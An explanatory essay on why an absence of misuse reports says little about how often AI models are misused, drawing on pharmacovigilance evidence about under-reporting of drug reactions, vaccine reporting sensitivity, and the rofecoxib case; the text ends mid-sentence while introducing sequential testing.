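# Why an absence of misuse reports says little about AI model misuse

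## How a misuse event becomes a report, or fails to

Companies that offer AI models to the public learn about misuse mainly through their own monitoring or from outsiders who notice a harm and report it. Either route can fail without the company knowing. A company with no reports of misuse may therefore have very little misuse, or it may have no good way of learning about it.

In November 2019, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a language model that anyone could download and run, and reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Over nine months of releasing the model in stages, the company had seen some talk of using it for spam and phishing, but no code written for that purpose and no actual instances. It added that it could not be aware of all threats. This was a fair account of what OpenAI had seen, but its value as evidence of what people did with GPT-2 depends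 on how likely OpenAI was to learn of misuse. Anyone with a downloaded copy could run it on a machine that OpenAI could not observe.

Misuse is a person's use of an AI model to cause or prepare harm, or in breach of the provider's rules against harm. Exposure is the amount of use in which misuse could have occurred, counted for example in conversations or users. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure more generally as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The misuse rate is the number of misuse events divided by exposure, for example 100 events per million conversations. A report is a message about a suspected misuse event that reaches whoever keeps count.

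Passive surveillance means waiting for others to send in reports, while active surveillance means searching a defined population or body of records for events, whether or not anyone reported them. *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug makers, describes the aim of active surveillance as a complete count of harmful events, made through a continuous process organised in advance.

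### Reports from outside the company

Suppose a person uses a chatbot to write a fraud letter and sends it to a thousand strangers. The provider would learn of this from outside only if someone noticed the harm, suspected that AI played a part, identified the model, knew where to send a report, and filed one.

Many misuse events go unreported because no one notices a harm. A stranger who deletes the letter has nothing to report, and a person who has only used a model to prepare a harm has not yet hurt anyone. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they tried to estimate trends in AI harms from public data. They could not tell whether harm per unit of exposure was rising or falling for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. They labelled both "unclassifiable".

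AI involvement is hard to suspect because generated text carries no reliable mark. In a 2019 survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave GPT-2's output an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text but still judged it too inaccurate to use alone. Someone who receives a fraud letter has no detector, and models now write far better than GPT-2 did.

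Even if the recipient suspects AI, the letter does not show which model produced it, and a brand name alone may be too little to act on. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that Anthropic's Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. A developer needs to know which of these were involved to fix a problem. Most reporting forms take only the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

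Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers they spoke to, who look for flaws in AI systems, did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a report sent to the wrong company may never reach the right one. The forms have between four and about twenty required fields, and only three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. The survey covers flaws of every kind, not just misuse, and the people consulted were experts with an interest in reporting, so an ordinary fraud victim would probably find reporting harder than they did.

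### Reports from the provider's own monitoring

A provider can detect misuse from the conversation itself, without a complaint from a victim. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers of monitoring. Fast classifiers, which sort text into acceptable and suspect, screen what users type and what the model answers. Slower, more thorough classifiers recheck whatever the fast ones flagged, and other monitors periodically search the stored logs for patterns that a real-time check would miss. Human reviewers then separate genuine cases from false alarms, which gets harder as the number of alerts grows.

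An event can drop out at any of these points. The classifier may not flag it, the reviewer may dismiss it, or, if a contract bars the provider from keeping a customer's conversations, there may be no log to search later. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Misuse is harder to detect than these operational incidents, which presumably nobody was trying to hide.

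After a reviewer confirms a case, only the company knows about it until the company discloses it, and the law requires few disclosures. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. California's law covers a short list of "critical safety incidents", such as harm from a catastrophic risk or a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and New York has adopted the same definition. The fraud letter doesn't meet that definition. These laws also don't require anyone to make the reports public, as Mengesha and colleagues note. A company can therefore have many confirmed cases of misuse that don't appear in any public record.

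### Expected reports

Write s for the reporting probability, the chance that a misuse event that happened leads to a report in a given channel. Then:

expected reports = exposure × misuse rate × s

The number of misuse events is exposure times the misuse rate. The share of those events that become reports is s, so the under-reporting rate is 1 − s. For reports from outside, s is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that all the earlier steps succeeded.

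In an invented example, someone notices the harm in 50% of misuse events, suspects AI in 30% of those, identifies the model in 20% of those, knows where to report it in 20% of those, and files a report in 30% of those. Multiplied together, these rates come to 0.18%, so 1,000 misuse events lead to about two reports. If events are reported independently of one another, there is roughly a one in six chance that the 1,000 events lead to no reports at all. Even if everyone who identified the model knew where to report it, the expected number of reports would rise only from about two to nine.

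Epidemiologists have long studied such chains. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan et al., 2011) sets out the steps for food poisoning: the ill person must seek care, someone must submit a specimen, the laboratory must test for the cause and find it, and the result must reach the health authorities. *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012* (2016) measured the steps for one region. In a household survey, 38.6% of people with diarrhoea had sought medical care. Hospitals took samples from 45.3% of their registered cases and cultured 29.9% of the samples. By these figures, only about 5% of episodes led to a culture, and those still needed a positive result and a report to the authorities.

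Once the steps have been measured, researchers can estimate the number of illnesses by dividing the confirmed cases by s. But hospital records don't show how many ill people never saw a doctor, so the researchers had to survey randomly chosen households to find out. Similarly, an AI provider can't determine s for misuse from the reports it receives.

### Three quantities in one count

A count of reports mixes how much people use the model, how much misuse comes with each unit of use, and how willing and able people are to report it. Only the product is visible. Each row of this table, again invented, leads to the same expected count:

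| Conversations | Misuse events per million | Misuse events | s | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 0.0018 | 1.8 |
| 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0018 | 1.8 |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which public incident reports can be checked against a record that is close to complete. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days, with penalties for those that do not. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these filings with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that contributors build mostly from news stories. The database had no self-driving incidents in 54% of the 85 months compared, but the mandatory filings showed at least one collision in every one of those months. The two sources differ somewhat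 in what they count, since journalists pass over minor bumps.

The same comparison shows why a count of incidents needs a measure of exposure. The number of incidents in the database stayed about flat from late 2020 to late 2024. The companies also had to report miles driven, and the number of incidents per mile drifted downwards, though the decline was not statistically significant. Without the mileage, nobody could have checked whether the cars were getting safer or just driving more.

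People's willingness to report also changes. According to the FDA, how many cases people report depends partly on time since a drug's launch, regulatory activity and media attention. When publicity or a warning increases reports without any increase in events, this is called stimulated reporting. The FDA's current database of reports covers drugs, devices, food and much else, and the agency says nobody can use the reports to estimate how often the events occur.

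Unlike a reader of public databases, an AI provider can usually count its own exposure. Dividing reports by exposure estimates the misuse rate times s, the fraction of misuse events that get reported. Since s cannot be more than 1, the result is a rough lower bound on the misuse rate, as long as the reports are genuine and not duplicates. With no reports, this lower bound is zero, so the provider learns nothing from it and needs an upper bound instead. Statisticians can calculate an upper bound on a rate from zero events, but the provider can apply that method to an absence of reports only if it can say how low s might be.

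An absence of reports is still some evidence. With s at the invented 0.0018, 10,000 misuse events would lead to about 18 reports. A provider that received none could reasonably rule out 10,000 events, if it had good grounds for the figure and the events were not all the work of one careful group. For some harms, s is high. The FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* gives examples. The agency had four reports of a serious bone-marrow condition within four months of approving the antibiotic linezolid in 2000, and the label changed. A single report of a patient paralysed after rib surgery revealed that a product used to stop bleeding could swell and press on the spinal cord. These harms were severe and unusual, and they came soon after the products were used. A provider can therefore learn something about similarly conspicuous misuse from an absence of reports, but almost nothing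 about fraud letters that no recipient would trace to a model.

### The comparison with drug safety

Drug regulators face this problem because companies test medicines on few people and then sell them to millions. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, reviewed the new medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. Companies had studied a median of 1,787 people per medicine before approval, and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 will most likely not occur among 1,787 people, but it will affect about 100 of the first million patients. Regulators have to learn of it afterwards, largely from voluntary reports by doctors and patients, and the median under-reporting rate across studies of such reports is 94%.

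Like drug makers, AI providers test before release and, as Sidhu and colleagues argue, still meet failures in real use that the tests did not anticipate. A provider that runs a model on its own computers has one advantage, because it handles every conversation and can often search them afterwards, whereas a drug maker does not see the patient take the drug.

Researchers have applied drug-safety methods to medical AI. In 2021, Embi proposed the name algorithmovigilance for monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, develop the idea through five practices from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reports, standardised data, assessment of causes, and publication of known harms. Their case report would record the system's version, its hardware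 and software, how it processed the data, and the sequence of events before the error. A provider trying to trace misuse to a particular model would want much of the same information. But Balendran and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that go wrong while doctors and nurses use them in good faith, so they can ask users to file the reports. A provider cannot expect people who misuse its model to report their own misuse.

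## Voluntary reports of drug reactions: how much they miss and why

Doctors and patients seldom have a reason to hide a drug reaction, but they don't report most reactions. Researchers know this because they can often find reactions by other means and check how many were reported to the regulator.

### How the Yellow Card scheme works

Britain has collected reports of suspected drug reactions through its Yellow Card scheme since 1964. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can report it online, in an app, by phone, or through some patient-record software. Patients have been able to report since 2005. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the scheme. Its chief safety officer, Alison Cave, writes in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* that the scheme receives around 60,000 reports in an average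 year. Patients and the public sent 23% of the reports in 2022, excluding those about Covid vaccines.

Nobody has to prove that a medicine caused harm before reporting it. The MHRA's experts judge whether the report suggests that the medicine caused the harm or that it would have happened anyway. Health minister Rosie Winterton said in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2004) that professionals report voluntarily, while drug companies must report by law. She added that all voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting and that the share of reactions reported is "very variable".

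A handful of reports can be enough to reveal a new danger. Cave gives the example of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The MHRA received a few reports that people taking it had developed calciphylaxis, a rare disease that causes wounds that do not heal. The agency looked for more evidence, then added a warning to the product information. In Chemist+Druggist's *Why aren’t pharmacists reporting more adverse drug reactions?*, the MHRA argues that under-reporting does not stop it from finding new dangers, because professionals are better at reporting serious reactions and those not listed in the product information.

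This is a fair defence of the scheme as a way to discover harms. If a medicine causes 1,000 cases of a rare disease and doctors report 5% of them, the MHRA receives about 50 reports, which it would probably notice. But it could not estimate the total number of cases from those reports without knowing the reporting rate. The defence is also weaker for harms that are common anyway, such as heart attacks, because regulators need active surveillance to detect an increase.

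### Measuring what the reports miss

To measure the reporting probability s, researchers need a second, fuller count of the same reactions. They might read the records of every patient on a ward, or question each patient, and then check which of the reactions they found are also in the regulator's files. If they find 200 reactions and the regulator has reports of 12 of them, the under-reporting rate is 94%.

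In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) searched for every study that allowed them to estimate the share of reactions that went unreported. They found 37 studies from 12 countries, which provided 43 estimates. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

Under-reporting rates did not differ significantly between hospitals and general practices overall, but they seemed to differ for serious reactions. In five general-practice studies, the median rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious or severe ones. In five hospital studies, the median for the more serious reactions was 95%. Another 19 studies each looked for particular serious reactions to particular drugs, and their median was 85%.

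The overall median is an unreliable correction factor because the estimates vary so widely. If 94% of reactions go unreported (the median estimate), each report represents about 17 reactions, since 1 divided by 0.06 is 16.7. At 82% the factor is about 6, and at 98% it is 50. A hundred reports could therefore mean about 560 reactions or 5,000, and half of the estimates lie outside that range. Small errors matter most where reporting is worst, because a move from 94% to 98% triples the estimated number of reactions.

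The underlying estimates are also imperfect, because even an intensive search misses some reactions. If nobody reported those either, the true under-reporting rate is higher than the measured one. But a thorough search also finds trivial reactions to long-established medicines, so some of the reports counted as missing were not needed. The MHRA does not particularly ask for reports of such reactions. It asks for reports of any suspected reaction that is serious, medically significant or harmful, and of every suspected reaction to newer medicines.

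Newer estimates vary just as widely. The MHRA's *Yellow Card* (2019), an appeal to professionals to report more, estimates that 10% of serious reactions and 2% to 4% of others are reported. The agency later warned against applying these figures to Covid vaccines, because public awareness of the scheme was high by then. Alatawi and Hansen's *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the number of reactions in the FDA's database with the number expected from national data on drug use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported to the FDA ranged from 0.01% to 44%.

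Even a dramatic injury may go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of the patient's skin die and peel away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* says that Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and the national reporting programme received reports of only 4% of them. The same review cites one Australian centre where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. An AI provider should therefore be cautious about relying on reports to learn of conspicuous misuse, because somebody will notice the harm but may not tell the provider.

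### Why professionals do not report

In 1976 the British physician W. H. W. Inman listed reasons why doctors do not report drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used a version extended by later researchers to sort the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries, most of them surveys of pharmacists, doctors and nurses. The table gives the main reasons. The percentages in its third column are shares of studies, so the 86% for ignorance is not the proportion of professionals who are ignorant of the rules.

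| Reason | What it covers | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what, where or how to report; believing that only serious or unexpected reactions count | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, postponing, forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market | 46% | 29% |
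| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity | Believing that it is nearly impossible to be sure the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
| No form | Having no report form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Legal fears | Fear of becoming involved in a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |
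| Payment | Believing that reporting should earn a reward | 22% | 22% |
| No obligation | Believing that reporting is someone else's job | 18% | 21% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing back about earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

Many health professionals don't report a reaction because they are unsure the drug caused it, although schemes such as Yellow Card ask only for a suspicion. Age, sex and profession made little difference to whether they reported. García-Abeijon and colleagues, who had done a similar review in 2009, found that little had changed since.

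These are people's own explanations, which may not be the real ones, because "I had no time" is easier to write on a survey than "I didn't care". Response rates were as low as 16%, and none of the 65 studies described the people who didn't answer. Someone who ignores a survey about reporting is probably also less likely to report. Few of the surveys used Inman's categories, so the reviewers had to fit differently worded answers into them. The ranking is therefore rough, though it barely changed when the reviewers looked only at the better half of the studies.

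### What happens when hospitals try to raise reporting

If healthcare professionals under-report drug reactions because they lack knowledge and time, training and easier forms should increase reporting. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024) reviewed trials of such measures in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. They found 15 studies with about 62,000 participants, all in large hospitals in high-income countries.

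The best-supported measure was an education session with a reminder card and a report form. Professionals who received these sent three times as many reports as those who carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9). The increase was larger for the reports that regulators most want. Reports of unexpected reactions rose nearly fivefold, and reports about new drugs, which only two studies measured, rose almost ninefold. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to the standard discharge form roughly doubled the number of reports. Shalviri and colleagues rated all of this evidence as low-certainty. They could not tell whether letters, links in electronic patient records or packages that included payments had any effect.

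García-Abeijon and colleagues are more optimistic about payments and electronic forms, but they accept that the gains from education fade and that hospitals have to repeat it.

Even after a tripling, professionals who reported 6% of reactions before the training would report only 18%, leaving 82% unreported. A hospital's number of reports can also triple while its number of reactions stays the same. None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so nobody knows how many of the extra reports were mistaken. An AI provider that simplified its reporting form could face the same uncertainty.

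### How the reporting probability varies between events

The United States has a separate voluntary system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Researchers have an unusually good check on it in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which connects vaccination data to the electronic health records of about nine million people. They can use it to find reactions whether or not anyone reported them. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, divided the rate of VAERS reports per million doses by the rate in the Datalink. They call the result reporting sensitivity, and it estimates s.

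They looked at two serious conditions. Anaphylaxis is a sudden, severe allergic reaction. In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves and causes weakness or paralysis, often weeks after the trigger. These are some of their results:

| Condition and vaccine | VAERS reports per million doses | Datalink cases per million doses | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 pandemic flu | 1.6 | 2.11 | 76% |
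| Anaphylaxis, measles, mumps and rubella | 1.31 | 5.14 | 25% |
| Anaphylaxis, seasonal flu | 0.2 | 1.53 | 13% |
| Guillain-Barré, human papillomavirus | 0.23 | 0.36 | 64% |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic flu, military men aged 17–44 | 3.35 | 6.08 | 55% |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic flu, civilian men aged 17–44 | 0.93 | 6.08 | 15% |
| Guillain-Barré, 2012–13 seasonal flu | 0.59 | 4.94 | 12% |

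All of these are far above the figure for a mild event. In an earlier study, the estimated probability of reporting was under 1% for a rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and 68% for paralytic polio after the oral polio vaccine. Severity clearly affects reporting, and someone who reads a VAERS count without allowing for it would badly underestimate how common rashes are.

But severity cannot explain why doctors reported 76% of anaphylaxis cases after one flu vaccine and 13% after others. Miller and colleagues point to the campaign for the 2009 pandemic vaccine, in which health authorities printed information about VAERS on immunisation cards and asked neurologists to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The military's own policy on reporting to VAERS may similarly explain the gap between military and civilian men, who were the same age and received the same vaccine. That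 comparison rests on only five military reports and eight civilian ones, and it assumes that the syndrome was equally common in both groups.

Miller and colleagues also suggest why doctors reported so few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the seasonal vaccine. The neurologists and intensive-care doctors who treat the syndrome do not usually give vaccinations, so they may not know that a patient recently had one.

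Some of these percentages are uncertain. The 64% for the human papillomavirus vaccine depends on a single Datalink case among 2.8 million doses, and a standard 95% interval for one observed case allows any reporting probability above about 11%. For a pneumococcal vaccine, Miller and colleagues obtained 13% from one set of VAERS reports and 27% from another. The higher figure covers somewhat different years and includes reports that nobody had checked against medical records. So even with a large independent record, an estimate of s can be off by a factor of two or more.

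Reporting also depends on where people live. When the FDA compared US counties by how many reports consumers sent it directly, the counties with the most had higher incomes, fewer rural residents and more primary care doctors. They also had more prescriptions per resident, so part of the difference may come from greater exposure to drugs. Still, a county may send few reports because it is poor and has few doctors, even if drug reactions are common there.

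### How the reporting probability varies over time

In 1984 Weber looked at British reports of reactions to seven ibuprofen-type painkillers. Reports peaked in the second year after approval and then declined. The usual explanation is that doctors stop reporting mild reactions once they are familiar with them. If this "Weber effect" held for drugs in general, regulators could allow for it by giving less weight to a lack of reports about an older drug.

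Later studies have mostly not found the Weber effect. A 2004 study confirmed it for the same class of painkillers in the FDA's database, but results for other classes were mixed. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010 and did not find the pattern. *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs* (Arora, Jalali and Vohora, 2017) followed 15 cancer-related drugs for five years after approval, covering 50,630 reports, and found five patterns, none identical to Weber's. Reports on four drugs rose every year, and reports on two fell in the second year. The pattern still appears occasionally. *Diverging Safety Signals* found it for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

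Arora and colleagues also had sales figures for seven of their 15 drugs, which show how misleading the raw counts can be. Reports on 13 of the 15 drugs rose in the second year, but reports per thousand units sold fell for five of the seven. Probably more patients were taking the drugs, and each unit sold led to fewer reports. The sales figures alone cannot show whether the drugs had become safer in use or doctors less inclined to report.

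Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Stimulated Reporting* that FDA safety alerts, which publicize a drug's risks, have little effect on most reporting, though they saw clear surges for a few drugs. For 43 drugs, they compared reports in the six months before and after the alert with reports in the same periods around a "sham alert", an arbitrary date five quarters earlier. Reports rose by at least half after seven of the real alerts and seven of the sham ones. The median change was 1% for real alerts and 9% for sham ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

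This is good evidence against a surge after every alert, but the design could hide real effects. The sham dates came more than a year earlier in each drug's life, when its use was probably growing faster, which would raise the sham figures. Hoffman and colleagues also counted reports without adjusting for use. If doctors prescribed a drug less after a warning, an unchanged count would mean each reaction had become more likely to be reported. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company that analyses these reports, so they had a commercial interest in finding them reliable.

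Studies of individual drugs more often find an effect. Hoffman and colleagues list several, including one from Italy in which three out of four regulatory warnings led to more reports. Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, cite research that links an increase in reports to the FDA's first action on a drug but not to its follow-up actions. The average effect of many alerts can therefore be near zero even if a few well-publicised first warnings have large effects.

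The clearest case is the statin cerivastatin, which could cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. FDA researchers had an independent estimate of how often this happened, so they could track the share of cases that were reported. After doctors received a warning letter, the estimated share reported to the FDA rose from 14.8% to 35.0%. That change would multiply the number of reports by 2.4 even if the number of cases stayed the same. An analyst who assumed a constant reporting probability would have concluded that the harm had more than doubled.

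Reporting can also grow steadily as a country builds up its system. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, note that reports in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018. Drug reactions are unlikely to have become ten times as common in six years.

So an AI provider's reporting probability from last year may be wrong this year. A news story about chatbot fraud could prompt victims to report things they would have ignored a month before. If reports drop after the story fades, the provider might credit its safeguards when people had only stopped thinking about the subject.

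### Which reasons apply to AI misuse

Ignorance and lethargy apply most directly to AI misuse, because the reporting channels are little known and the forms are long, as Longpre and colleagues described. A British doctor can report a reaction to any medicine to one address, but a fraud victim would first have to work out which company's model to complain about. Indifference and the lack of feedback probably apply too, since someone who has lost a small sum to a scam has little reason to think one more report would matter.

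Uncertainty about the cause is a bigger obstacle to reporting AI misuse than to reporting drug reactions. A doctor usually knows which medicines the patient took and is unsure only whether one of them caused the symptoms. Training can help, because doctors can report a reaction on suspicion alone. The recipient of a fraudulent letter often has no reason even to suspect that an AI model wrote it. A bank's fraud investigator sees the stolen money but not the tool that wrote the letter, much like a neurologist who sees a patient's symptoms but doesn't know about the vaccination.

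Complacency may lead doctors to assume that a drug on the market is safe, whereas people who notice AI misuse may assume that the provider has already seen the conversation. Unlike a drug maker, the provider sometimes has seen what happened, but it may have kept no record of the conversation or failed to flag it.

Other reasons for not reporting drug reactions apply poorly to AI misuse. A doctor may worry about being sued over a drug he or she prescribed, but a fraud victim has no similar reason to worry. The worry would be more realistic for a business whose employee misused a model or whose product gave the fraudster access to one. Disputes about payment and professional duty also matter less, because members of the public have no professional duty to report. Patients who suffer a reaction usually want help with it, but the person who misuses a model knows the most about the misuse and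 has good reason to conceal it, as some users of opioid painkillers do.

The remedies are limited for the same reason. Hospitals can train their staff because they know who the staff are. An AI provider could offer similar training to bank fraud teams, police and social media moderators, but not to everyone who might receive a fraudulent letter. Gains like those seen in hospitals would also be too small. In the invented fraud example, 0.18% of misuse events led to a report, and tripling that rate would still leave more than 99% of them unreported.

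## Rofecoxib: a common harm that passive reporting could not show

Doctors often don't report drug reactions they suspect, but most had no reason to suspect that the painkiller rofecoxib was causing one. Merck sold it as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, largely to people with arthritis. It increased the risk of heart attack, but heart attacks are common among older people whether or not they take the drug. More than 80 million people worldwide had used rofecoxib by the time Merck withdrew it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

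### Why each heart attack looked ordinary

The background rate of an event is how often it happens without the drug. In studies of similar painkillers, the comparison groups had between 7.9 and 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for a year). Suppose the rate is 10 and a doctor has 50 patients on rofecoxib. Without the drug, the group would have about one heart attack every two years. If the drug doubled the risk, the group would have about one a year, and no doctor could distinguish that increase from chance.

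Heart disease in patients taking rofecoxib usually had another possible explanation too. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) point out in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* that doctors prescribed the drug for rheumatic diseases, which themselves raise the risk of heart disease.

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that he had decided to study rofecoxib because even a small relative increase in heart attacks could harm tens of thousands of Americans (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). Millions of people would take the drug, and heart attacks are fairly common.

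### The trials that revealed the harm

Merck developed rofecoxib to relieve pain without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. In 2000 a large trial called VIGOR compared the two drugs. About 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. No group took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA added information about the risk to the drug's label in 2002.

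In *COX-2 Inhibitors*, an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, Drazen (2005) criticises the response to VIGOR because nobody started a trial mainly to find out whether the drug harmed the heart. The manufacturers of rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, instead tested them for new uses and monitored patients' hearts during those trials.

One of these trials, reported by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, tested whether rofecoxib could stop growths in the bowel from returning. It randomly assigned 1,287 patients to take 25 mg a day and 1,299 to take a placebo. A committee reviewed possible heart attacks, strokes and other blood clots without knowing which treatment each patient had taken, and confirmed such events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo. Per year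 of follow-up, the risk was 1.92 times as high with rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Ten patients died in each group. The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and led Merck to withdraw the drug.

The trial had 108 centres in 29 countries, so the average centre saw fewer than one of these 72 patients. The doctors who treated them could not have noticed the difference. The researchers found it only because they looked for the same events in both groups and added up the results.

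### Heart attacks in the Kaiser records

Graham had meanwhile looked for the harm in ordinary medical records. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), Graham, Campen and colleagues used data from Kaiser Permanente, which provides health care to more than 6 million people in California. Among about 1.4 million adults who had filled a prescription for rofecoxib or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001, they found 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease, meaning either a sudden cardiac death or a heart attack that led to hospital admission. They matched each case with up to four other patients of the same age and sex in the same region, and compared which painkillers the two groups were taking.

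The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high for patients on rofecoxib as for patients on celecoxib (95% interval 1.10 to 2.32). At doses above 25 mg a day the ratio was 3.58, but the interval was very wide (1.27 to 10.11) because the estimate was based on only ten cases. Naproxen did not appear to protect the heart, which was evidence against Merck's explanation of VIGOR.

Only 68 of the 8,143 patients, less than 1%, were taking rofecoxib when they fell ill. Someone who read all the cases without a comparison group would have had little reason to single out the drug.

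The choice of comparison group also affected the result. When Graham and colleagues compared rofecoxib with no recent use of such painkillers, the ratio fell to 1.34, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.82, which is consistent with no effect. Celecoxib was a reasonable comparison because doctors prescribed it for the same complaints. But Kaiser's celecoxib patients already had more heart disease, so the comparison depended on adjusting for that correctly.

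Graham and colleagues also estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The calculation has this form:

extra cases = person-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

The researchers used a relative risk of 2 for the standard dose and 5 for the high dose. At a background rate of 7.9 cases per 1,000 person-years, the standard dose would add 7.9 cases per 1,000 person-years and the high dose would add 31.6. The researchers applied these relative risks to an estimated 106.7 million US prescriptions, 17.6% of them for the high dose.

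Both relative risks came from Merck's trials, not from the Kaiser records. Graham told the Senate that the report of the Kaiser study had earlier estimated nearly 28,000 extra cases, which he called extremely conservative. The higher range assumes that ordinary patients faced the same relative risk as people in the trials, some of whom took the drug daily for up to three years. In the bowel trial, clot rates in the two groups were similar for the first 18 months, so patients who took rofecoxib briefly may have faced little extra risk. Graham and colleagues reply that the trial was too small to show an early difference. Their Kaiser patients on the standard dose had taken it for an average of 113 days before falling ill. The true number is therefore quite uncertain, but even the estimate of 28,000 heart attacks is large.

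### What the voluntary reports showed

Patadia and colleagues searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions, which collects reports from more than 100 countries. The first report they found that listed rofecoxib as the suspected cause of a heart attack arrived in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's launch. Their statistical test for an unusual number of reports first gave a signal in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

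By the end of 2010 the database held 2,422 such reports. About 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal, but people mostly reported them afterwards. The number of reports jumped sharply in 2006 and 2008, when nobody was taking rofecoxib. Patadia and colleagues attribute the increase to publicity and suggest that lawyers may have encouraged some people to report. Anyone judging by when the reports arrived would have concluded that the harm grew after the drug left the market.

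The silence before 2003 may be partly due to the search terms. Patadia and colleagues list three diagnostic terms they searched for, but not "myocardial infarction", the general medical term for a heart attack, so the search would have missed earlier reports under that term. But the late surge is hard to explain by coding alone, because the database also recorded when each heart attack took place.

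### How active surveillance works

Active surveillance does not depend on a doctor's suspicion. For a drug such as rofecoxib, it would work like this:

1. Choose a defined population, such as everyone enrolled with certain health insurers.
2. Use prescription records to find out who took the drug, and for how long.
3. Choose a comparison group, ideally people who took another drug for the same complaint. Use its rate of heart attacks to calculate how many to expect among the drug's users.
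4. Count the heart attacks that the users actually had, according to their medical records.
5. Repeat the comparison as new data arrive.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test as data accumulate makes a false alarm more likely. If the drug is harmless, one test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, and ten tests have about a 19% chance of at least one. Sequential tests require stronger evidence each time the data are checked, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%.

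One such test is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. In its simplest form, let μ be the number of events expected so far and c the number observed. When c is larger than μ, the researchers calculate:

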